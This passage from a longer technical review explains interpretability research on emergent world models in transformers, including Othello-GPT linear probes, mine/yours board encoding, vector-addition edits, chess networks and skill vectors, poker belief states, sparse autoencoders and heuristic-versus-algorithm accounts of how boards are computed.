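Neel Nanda thought that the nonlinear probe and the gradient-descent edits might be too powerful to trust. His write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes how he looked at single neurons instead and noticed that some fired on every other move. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, and on even-numbered moves it responded to the opposite colours. In both cases, the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move.

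This is a sensible way to encode the board. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and the same rules apply to both, so a disc's colour matters only in relation to whose turn it is. But it defeats a linear probe for black and white. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. The colour is then the product of the two:

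| Player to move | Owner of the disc | t | m | t × m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | yours | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

Suppose that some weighted sum, at + bm + k, were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding them gives 2k > 0, so k has to be positive. The two white cases require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, and adding those makes k negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both. A nonlinear probe has no such difficulty, since two ReLU units are enough:

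ReLU(t + m) + ReLU(−t − m)

This equals 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones. Nanda speculates that the original nonlinear probe had learned something of the kind.

The same reasoning explains the linear probe's high error rate. A linear probe can easily detect whether a square is occupied, because a weighted sum of the moves gives the answer. On average, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that classifies all of these correctly and guesses the colour of the other 47% will be wrong on about 23.5% of squares, and the linear probe's error rates on the synthetic version ranged from 20.4% to 23.1%.

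Nanda and colleagues therefore relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty and trained linear probes again. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the comparison on a network that they had trained themselves. The accuracy of the linear probes, in per cent, was:

| Layer | Mine/yours, Nanda and colleagues | Mine/yours, Hazineh and colleagues | Black/white, Hazineh and colleagues |
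|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 75.8 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 75.7 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 75.6 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 75.4 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 74.9 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 74.9 |

The two mine/yours columns are nearly identical, and the black/white column stays within about two points of what guessing the colours would give. Always choosing the most common state for a given square and move number scores 61.8%.

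Before the joint paper, Nanda first trained one probe only on black's turns and another only on white's. Each was nearly perfect for the player it was trained on, and worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he swapped the labels. If the network had encoded black and white directly, he would not have needed to swap them. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted a hidden linear representation beforehand, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

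An accuracy of 99% still has to be compared with what the moves give away for free. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every probe score between a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg revisited four influential probing studies in this way, including the one on Othello, and found that some of their claims hold while the input text largely explains others. For Othello, the figures above imply that a probe that identified the occupied squares but guessed their colours would be right about 76.5% of the time, which gives a rough floor. The ceiling is 100% because the moves determine the position. The best mine/yours probe, at 99.6%, closes (99.6 − 76.5) / (100 − 76.5), or about 98%, of the gap between floor and ceiling,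 while the black/white probes in the table close none of it.

### Editing the board by adding a vector

If the board is linear, changing it should not require gradient descent, and Nanda and colleagues tested this with the vector additions described earlier. Besides flipping discs, they erased some, which the first study had not tried. The average numbers of errors were:

| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent on nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
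|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding one fixed vector is simpler than editing activations by gradient descent, works at least as well, and provides better evidence. Gradient descent can find an activation that satisfies the probe but that the network would never produce, which Nanda had worried about. Adding a fixed vector makes this much less likely.

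They also found that a linear probe can tell which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs reduced the average error from 1.69 without intervention to 0.49. The network therefore makes some use of this feature too, although the edit was clearly less precise than editing the board representation.

These error counts make the edits look slightly more effective than they are, because they record which moves rank highest, not how probable each one is. In Nanda's case studies, moves that an edit had made legal usually remained less probable than moves that had been legal all along. The edits also have to cover enough layers, possibly because later layers can partly undo them. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random activations and so encourages a network to store information redundantly.

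Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets most of the conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a world model. It is learned, because no simple function of the moves gives the owner of each disc (though one does give the empty squares). It is emergent, because different boards can allow the same set of legal moves, so even perfect predictions don't reveal the whole board. It is also causal. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes recent work as having converged on a looser working definition: an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. The probe results alone would satisfy that definition.

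*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual view that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Probes can't show how the network carries out the update, so answering that question requires studying its circuits.

### Where the board is readable but has no effect

The idea that the network first works out the board and then the legal moves does not fit the whole game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's provisional predictions included exactly the legal moves. They obtained these predictions by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each layer. From about move 30, halfway through a game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became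 more common as the game went on. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

One explanation is that predicting legal moves gets easier late in the game. Few squares are empty, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule that ignores most of the board may be enough. The network's representation of the board still matters, however, since edits to late positions reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to have more than one way to arrive at a legal move, so its representation of the board does not fully determine its predictions.

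Hazineh and colleagues found a sharper separation between the board information a probe can read and the information the network uses. They edited one layer at a time and compared the resulting scores for all moves with those from a game that really had the target board. Edits in the middle layers worked well, particularly early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no visible effect on the predicted next move, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there. They also trained single-layer networks, the smallest of which chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A probe could read the board from these about as accurately as from the first layer of a deep network, but editing the board representation did not change the predictions in the right way. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer behaved much like the full-sized one.

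Part of this follows from the architecture. Only the unembedding remains after the last layer, so nothing can turn an edited board into a new set of legal moves. The same is true after the only layer of a single-layer network. This is also a reason to be cautious about probes at the end of a network, since the board they detect may be left over from a computation that has already finished.

### Separating the square from the colour

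A linear probe treats "mine on D4" and "mine on D5" as two unrelated directions out of 192. Nothing in it records that both concern the same player or that the squares are neighbours. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has one vector for each square and one for each state. (They call the three states colours, though they are the same mine, yours and empty as before.) A linear map converts the activation into a matrix B, and the score for state c on square s is

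score(s, c) = r_s · B · f_c

where r_s is the vector for the square and f_c the vector for the state.

On a board with only two squares, the square vectors could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state vectors (1, 1) for "mine", (1, −1) for "yours" and (−1, 0) for "empty". If the first square is mine and the second is empty, B has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The first square's vector picks out the first row, which scores 2 for "mine", 0 for "yours" and −1 for "empty". The second square's vector picks out the second row, which scores −1, −1 and 1 with the same three state vectors.

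On Othello-GPT, a compressed probe with 52 numbers per square and 2 per state was 99% accurate. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Standard matrix compression to the same number of parameters reached only 85%, and needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%, so the result isn't just due to overlap between the linear directions that any method could compress. The probe is also relevant to how much of the residual stream the board takes up. Nanda had estimated 128 of the 512 dimensions, at two per square, and the matrix B in the compressed probe has 104 entries.

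The square vectors reflect the layout of the board, which the network was never given. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares account for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. Lee and colleagues compared this with a probe trained on artificial activations, in which every combination of square and state had its own random vector but the boards came from real games. For that probe, the distances accounted for 24% of the variation, so the statistics of Othello positions explain only part of the geometry.

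Edits based on this probe brought the errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. However, Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths for every test case, which makes a low error easier to reach. They also explicitly do not claim that Othello-GPT itself multiplies square vectors by state vectors. Their result concerns the structure that the linear directions share, and is evidence of what the philosophers in the previous section call a structural correspondence between the activations and the board. They did not test whether later layers respond to the distances between the square vectors, as exploitation would require.

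### Chess

Random Othello games are unusual training data for a language model, and the board was harder to read from the network trained on human games. One possible reason was the small number of human games. Adam Karvonen tested this in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* by training on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello dataset.

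The two networks read each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicted the next character. The smaller had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, rated roughly 1300 Elo, they scored 46% and 64% respectively, counting a draw as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from all those in the training data by the tenth turn.

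A chess square has more possible states than an Othello square, since it can be empty or hold any of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen therefore trained 64 linear probes with 13 classes each, using one set of 64 for white's moves and another for black's so that no probe had to account for whose turn it was. On 10,000 held-out games, the best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one. Probes on untrained networks still reached about 75% because so many squares are empty, but they did much worse on the pieces. For bishops, their F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.48, compared with 0.98 or more for the trained networks.

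A chess board is probably easier to track than an Othello board, as Nanda points out. Pieces never change colour, and a network can often find a piece by looking up where it last moved. But the record of a move usually omits the square the piece came from, and Karvonen notes that the board is not a linear function of the input. The chess network's representation of the board is therefore also learned, though perhaps less impressive than the Othello network's.

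For the interventions, Karvonen let the network choose a move, identified the piece that it was about to move, and subtracted that piece's direction from the stream. The text of the game stayed the same. Five new moves, sampled from the edited network, then showed whether it still tried to use the missing piece. Over 5,000 positions, the shares of legal moves were:

| Network | Legal with the piece removed, no edit | Legal with the piece removed, after edit | Legal on the original board, after edit |
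|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The last column is lower because some of the new moves go to or through the square where the deleted piece still stands on the real board, so they are legal only on the edited board.

These edits are less precise than those in Othello, as removing one pawn also made the other pawns fainter in the probe's output. Trying different edit strengths for each position raised the success rate to about 98%, so part of the shortfall comes from using a single strength for all positions. In the smaller network, an edit at one well-chosen middle layer reached 85.5%. The same edit at the last layer reached only 42.5%, hardly better than no edit, which agrees with what Hazineh and colleagues found in Othello.

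### The players' skill

In human games, strong and weak players often choose different moves in the same position, so a network that predicts moves should benefit from estimating the players' skill. Karvonen trained a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained one. An earlier attempt to predict exact ratings had an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network, but this was less informative because most players in the data have similar ratings.

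To test whether the network uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector". Subtracting this vector from the larger network cut its score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score only to 72.3%. Almost any damage makes a network play worse, but after the subtraction this one still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the drop.

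The clearest result came from games that began with 20 random moves. The larger network scored 16.7% from these positions, and adding the skill vector raised its score to 43.2%, or 2.6 times as much. The smaller network's score doubled. The networks probably predict more weak moves in these games because the random openings resemble play between very weak players. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

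The network's representation of player skill is much like the sentiment neuron. It tracks a single quantity that cannot be read from any one character of the input or any single prediction, and changing it alters the network's behaviour in the expected direction. Part of the larger network's ability went unused when the game looked like one between beginners, so a network's playing strength can be a poor measure of what it has learned.

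### Chess and checkers networks that fit less well

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) later reached a much less favourable conclusion about chess. They trained 24 chess networks with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods, then played them against programs that try to provoke an illegal move. One of these programs always chooses the legal move after which a board probe is most wrong. If a network relies on the board that the probe reads, this program should be effective at provoking illegal moves.

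This program provoked an illegal move in 54% to 89% of games against the three networks trained in the ordinary way on random games. An opponent that moved at random did better, provoking one in 67% to 95% of games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the extracted board has no causal role in predicting the next token.

However, the probes in this study read the last layer, where edits failed in Othello and in Karvonen's smaller chess network. The board there can be inaccurate without affecting the network's moves if the network has already used a better one in the middle layers. The study is good evidence against trusting a probe at the last layer. Editing the middle layers of the same networks would test more directly whether they use a board at all.

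Checkers is a weaker case. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks of up to 8 layers on either 22,607 human games or 16 million synthetic ones. Linear probes read the board more accurately from these networks than from untrained ones, and more accurately from deeper layers, but accuracy stayed below 90%. The networks trained on synthetic games rarely produced a fully legal sequence, though a single wrong character was enough to make a sequence invalid. Probes still read the board about as well from them as from the networks trained on human games. Joshi and colleagues did no interventions and describe their finding as "a hint" of a world model. Their result supports the first premise but does not test the second.

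### Seven language models and what they share

Othello-GPT is very small, and its creators trained it from scratch. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports results from training seven existing language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The larger ones have about 7 billion parameters. Yuan and Søgaard trained versions of each model with and without its earlier training on text.

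With the full synthetic dataset, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 20,000 synthetic games, models with no prior training on text made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, and prior training on text raised the error rate more often than it lowered it. Models were also worse at producing two moves in a row, with error rates of about 3% to 6% even with the full synthetic dataset.

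The more ambitious part of the study is what Yuan and Søgaard call unsupervised grounding. They report up to 99% accuracy and take this to mean that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. The method comes from machine translation, where it aligns the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. Here it looks for a linear map that makes the activations of one Othello model resemble those of another. A second network is trained to distinguish the mapped activations from the real ones, and the map is adjusted until that network can no longer tell them apart. The reported accuracy is the average similarity between the aligned activations, which ranged from 73% to 97% for the pairs of models that they list.

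This comparison maps one model's activations to another's, not to a board, so a high score shows that the two models organise the same games in a similar way. This could be because both represent the board, but it could also be because both encode the latest move or how far the game has progressed. For this test, Yuan and Søgaard used models that had been trained on only 20,000 games and had not yet mastered the rules. They give no figures for untrained models. For Bart and Mistral on synthetic games, the similarity was 97% without matched examples but only 79% with them, although matched examples should make alignment easier.

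Yuan and Søgaard offer some direct evidence about the layout of the board, though not about which discs are where. In the examples they show, the square whose vector is closest to that of the predicted move is also next to it on the board. They show that many architectures can learn to predict legal Othello moves, and that the activations of these architectures converge to some degree. On the two premises at issue here, their evidence is weaker than that of the earlier studies, because they neither read a board state from the larger models nor edited one. They themselves consider their evidence considerably stronger.

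### Poker, where part of the state is hidden

In Othello and chess, the moves so far determine the position. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so even a perfect predictor has to work with probabilities. If z stands for the hidden cards, the best prediction of the next token is a weighted average over everything they might be:

p(next token | history) = sum over z of p(next token | z, history) × p(z | history)

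The last factor, called a belief state, describes how likely each possible set of hidden cards is, given everything that has happened in the hand. A world model in this setting would need to contain such beliefs or something equivalent.

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) generated more than two million hands of Texas Hold'em with six simulated players, hid some of the tokens, and trained a GPT-2-style network with 87 million parameters to fill them in. They then probed the network for the rank of a hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, and for equity, a player's estimated chance of winning, which they calculated by simulation. A linear probe identified the rank about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. They showed the network only the first player's private cards. A nonlinear probe's predictions of equity had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated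 values and accounted for about a third of the variation.

The rank of a hand is a weak test because it follows from cards that appear in the text. A nonlinear probe might calculate the rank from those cards, and Kamel and colleagues report no untrained network or control task that would rule this out. The gap between the two probes resembles the one in the first Othello study, but nobody has yet closed this one by changing the labels. Both signals were also strongest in the first few layers and faded afterwards, whereas the Othello board becomes more readable with depth. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token. The early layers could equally just contain the cards in a form that makes the probe's own calculation easier.

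Equity comes closer to what makes poker different, since it depends on cards the network can't see. But it is only one number, and two players can have the same chance of winning while holding very different beliefs about their opponents' cards, so a probe for equity does not recover the belief state. Kamel and colleagues report no interventions either, and it remains unknown whether changing the network's equity estimate would change the bets and folds it predicts.

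## How the board is computed: one procedure or many local rules

A person who follows an Othello game from its record can update a board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only 8 layers. Each layer can read only what the layers below it have computed at earlier positions. If the board after move 20 is finished at the sixth layer, the computation for move 21 can't use it before the seventh, and by move 23 there are no layers left. The network therefore has to work out most of each board afresh from the list of moves. Probes and edits show that it does so successfully, but they don't show what procedure it uses.

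Most of the difficulty comes from the flips. Garg measured this by comparing a probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. A nonlinear probe for black, white and empty was right about 89% of the time, which closed only 45% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. These figures imply that the baseline itself gets about four squares in five right. Garg adds that a baseline with rough rules of thumb for the flips would score higher still.

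### A neuron that covers one row

In 2024 a group of student researchers in a training programme under Neel Nanda studied how the network computes the board, work that Melanie Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. They found that the network identifies occupied squares in a fairly simple way. For the latest move, the token's embedding and a dedicated neuron in the first layer both mark the square as filled. For earlier moves, attention heads in the first layer bring the information forward, with one head for the previous move and another for the move before that. The students checked this on 50 games and only conjectured that other heads handle the remaining moves.

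Working out who owns each disc is harder. The students traced one neuron in the second layer that implements this rule: if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". (It is now the other player's turn, so "yours" means the player who has just moved.)

The rule is right when B4 and C4 held opposing discs and D4 held one of the mover's own, since all three then belong to the mover. But the neuron checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied. If A4 was legal because of a diagonal and D4 is empty, nothing in the row flips, yet the neuron still pushes all three squares towards "yours". When the neuron misfires, the network still reaches the correct owners, but in later layers. The rule applies only to this row, so the neuron does nothing for the same pattern one row down.

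The students then applied a board probe to the residual stream after every layer. The estimate for a square often rose and fell several times in the first five layers before it settled at about the sixth. One would expect this if many fallible rules each raised or lowered the estimate. But the students trained the probe on a late layer and used it on all of them, so some of the movement may come from changes in how the network encodes the board.

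The students also studied how the model gets from the board to a move. In Othello, 1,036 line patterns can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The students found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one particular move with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered about 75% of all the patterns. Ablating a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, ablation raised it by 15 points, perhaps because those neurons even out the probabilities of the legal moves. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is a useful shortcut because some moves, such as those to a corner, can't be legal in the first few turns.

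The students' best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent local rules. They called their report interim and said they couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm. The evidence on how the network computes the board, as opposed to how it uses the board, is limited to one neuron studied in detail and the fluctuating estimates.

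### Decision trees for every neuron

Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from 320 facts about the game, covering the state of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each path through a tree had at most four questions. A path that ends in high activation translates into a rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", and a neuron's full description joins these rules with "or".

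In the sixth layer (layer 5, counting from zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. When the researchers replaced these neurons with the outputs of their trees, layer by layer, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance dropped sharply.

A finer test asked whether the neurons do what their rules describe. For each square, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where the other did. For the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 block, the results were:

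| Effect on the move's probability | Legal by the matching pattern | Legal by the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The separation was weaker for the 12 squares around the centre. Even in the table, about two thirds of the moves kept more than a tenth of their probability after the neurons for their pattern were removed, so the network must have other ways to recognise them. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board, and they class these circuits as not rule-based.

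The trees receive the true board as input, and they explain neurons best in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network mostly turns a board into legal moves. They explain neurons less well in the earlier layers, which build the board. This matters for the third premise because it means the best evidence for local rules concerns how the network uses the board after building it.

Singh and colleagues report another result that counts against scattered, unconnected rules. They removed the probe's directions from the activations after the sixth layer and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three states. However many rules help compute the board, their results seem to be stored along the same directions.

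A network can even store the boards of games with different rules in the same place. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained single networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The directions representing the two boards were nearly the same, and a probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probe.

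### What sparse autoencoders recover

Single neurons may be the wrong units, which is one reason to try sparse autoencoders on the same networks. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 of them on a chess network and as many on Othello-GPT, using activations from the sixth layer. Because the true board is known, they could score the features in two ways. Coverage takes each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", finds the one feature that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores. Reconstruction uses every feature that is right at least 95% of the time about some fact, and compares the board they jointly describe with the real one. The best scores were:

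| Score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoder features capture most of the board, but rarely with one feature per square. A feature that responds to a common arrangement of several pieces, including a knight on f3, would produce this result. Whenever it is active, there is a knight on f3, but it stays inactive when the knight is there in a different arrangement. Karvonen and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap between autoencoders and probes that autoencoders don't capture everything the network encodes about the board. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they are trained on the correct answers.

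Some of the chess features apply across the whole board. One is active when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand, and another is active when a move would answer a diagonal check by creating a pin. These features are more abstract than the rule for A4, but each could still combine the outputs of many detectors that cover a few squares each.

### A compact procedure for shuffled objects

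Transformers can learn something closer to an algorithm when the task allows it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements and report the order after each one. Take three objects in the order ABC and four instructions:

| Step | Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | BAC |
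| 2 | Swap the last two | BCA |
| 3 | Swap the first two | CBA |
| 4 | Move the first to the end | BAC |

Working down the table takes four steps in sequence. The alternative is to combine the instructions in pairs before applying them. Steps 1 and 2 turn any order XYZ into YXZ and then YZX, so together they move the first item to the end. Steps 3 and 4 turn XYZ into YXZ and then XZY, so together they swap the last two items. Both pairs can be combined at the same time. A second round combines the two results, turning XYZ into YZX and then YXZ, so all four steps together swap the first two items. Applied to ABC, this gives BAC, as in the table. Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 instructions.

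To find out which method the models use, the researchers changed the first instruction and then restored the original activations for part of the sequence at one layer. The stretch of early positions that no longer matters should grow by one position per layer in a step-by-step procedure, but double with each layer in pairwise combination, which is roughly what they saw. The share of sequences whose final order linear probes could read also grew about exponentially with depth, which is consistent with pairwise combination. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, but they caution that although the pairwise method would produce these patterns, the patterns don't prove that the models use it.

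Some models also used a shortcut. Each order of three objects requires either an odd or an even number of swaps, and it is easy to track which. In the example the total is odd, which rules out three of the six possible orders, including ABC. These models worked out in their early layers whether the total was odd or even, and used pairwise combination to choose among the remaining three orders. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Models without the shortcut generally handled longer sequences better, but both kinds failed abruptly not far beyond the length they were trained on.

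Shuffles suit the pairwise method because combining any two of the six gives one of the same six. In Othello, however, the discs that a move flips depend on the whole board, so the joint effect of two moves can't be looked up in a short table. This may be why nobody has found an equally compact procedure in Othello-GPT. It is also unknown whether language models use pairwise combination to follow situations described in ordinary text; Li, Guo and Andreas leave this question open.

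### Arithmetic by many small votes

Language models appear not to use the well-known compact algorithms for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four general language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce the answer.

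One of these neurons is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron does the same for results ending in 8, and a third for results between 140 and 160. None of them computes 226 − 68, but 158 is the only number whose logit all three raise. Ameisen and colleagues traced parallel paths that work similarly when Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59.

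Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rule types like these. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the prompts it applies to, and by less on other prompts. The prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit.

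The researchers chose the types of rule by hand, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a type to count as an example of it. Llama 3 also reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it harder for the model to add digit by digit as children do. A model that reads single digits might learn a different method.

### Whether many rules can make up a world model

Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board internally and uses that representation. But she also requires a world model to be abstract and easy to use, and a bag of heuristics seems to her to be neither. She compares such a bag to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' motions fairly well by adding circles to circles, and contrasts it with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She argues that a person who knows Othello could immediately play on a 10-by-10 board, where rules about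 particular squares such as A4 and B4 would be little help. Mitchell thinks people probably use heuristics too, but suspects that limited memory and energy force them to form more general models, whereas a large network has room for a huge number of special cases. Balogh and Jelasity also cite the students' report as evidence that the network's world model is fragmented.

The opposing view is that a network can have both local rules and a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires that a simple readout of the activations match the board, however the network computes those activations. If many local rules together produce an accurate representation of the board, and later layers use it to choose moves, then the rules implement the world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite Othello-GPT as a network that has a world model and also relies on brittle heuristics.

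A single procedure can also look like many local rules. An ordinary program for finding legal Othello moves might loop over 64 squares and 8 directions. A transformer must run all of those checks at once, as 512 separate tests, each tied to one square and one direction. Anyone who examined them one at a time would see only local rules. A true bag of heuristics, however, has no short description that generates the whole list. The network's rules amount to the flanking rule written out many times if it has a version of the A4 rule for every row, column and diagonal, but not if the versions differ haphazardly from place to place. The decision trees could be used to check this, but Singh and colleagues report no such comparison.

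The reply to Mitchell seems right on the narrow point, because an accurate board that the network uses is a world model in the map sense, however the network computes it. But the reply doesn't answer her point about the 10-by-10 board, which is about how far the model would extend.

### What each side predicts for rare positions

If the local rules are an incomplete patchwork, the model's errors should cluster in positions where the usual rules misfire and too few others correct them. If the local rules together amount to the full rules of the game, the model should have little trouble with unfamiliar positions. The successful edits to boards that legal play can't reach favour the second prediction, but a patchwork could also handle such a board if each line on it is familiar.

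A forced pass is a better test. When a player has no legal move, the opponent moves twice in a row, and the game record doesn't mark the pass. A network that assumed alternating turns would then assign every disc to the wrong player. Garg found that Othello-GPT's top choice was legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass, against 99.94% overall. Its error rate was about 20 times as high after a pass, but it evidently did much better than it would have by assuming alternating turns. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability assigned to illegal moves instead of whether the top choice was legal. This probability was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58.

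Chess offers evidence for both sides. Balogh and Jelasity tested networks against several opponents, one of which always played the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable. It provoked an illegal move in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. The network trained in the ordinary way on the largest set of random games made an illegal move in 67% of games against random moves, 52% against the moves it rated least likely, and 17% against the moves it rated most likely. So the networks have many gaps that a targeted search can find, but the most improbable moves don't lead to them especially often.

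Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found much more robust behaviour. They removed every position with extra queens or other surplus pieces from the training data of a 270-million-parameter network, then tested it on such positions. Its moves were legal 97.2% of the time, and 90.2% of the time on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. However, this network receives the board as input, so it never has to work it out from the moves. Separate rules for how a knight moves, one for each square, would also work on a board with 15 knights.

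Neither chess study distinguishes rare positions from rare patterns within positions, and the two views differ most in what they predict for rare patterns. For Othello, one could count how often each of the 1,036 patterns occurs in the training games and check whether the network's errors mostly involve the rarest ones.

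## Object recognition in text drawings and in images

Visual categories such as eyes and dogs lack the exact rules that determine what is on each square of a chess or Othello board. Researchers have still looked for such categories inside models, in three settings. A model trained only on text may have learned how things look from descriptions. It may also have to recognise an object drawn in typed characters or in code. A vision-language model has to recognise objects in photographs, which are first processed by a separate network called a vision encoder. A result from one setting may not apply to another, because with photographs the encoder may have done much of the recognition before the language model begins.

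### An eye in characters and in code

ASCII art uses typed characters to form a picture, such as a face with two @ signs for eyes. SVG is a file format that describes a picture as a list of shapes in code. A simple smiley needs only a large yellow circle, two small black circles and a curve. The code gives their positions and sizes as numbers and does not have to contain the word "face" or "eye".

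Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied how Anthropic's Claude models process text drawings. They used Claude to generate smileys in ASCII and SVG, deleted all comments and descriptions, and examined which sparse autoencoder features activated in a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature activated on the eyes of both faces and on prose about eyes in several languages. They found similar features for mouths, noses, ears, dogs and cats, in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

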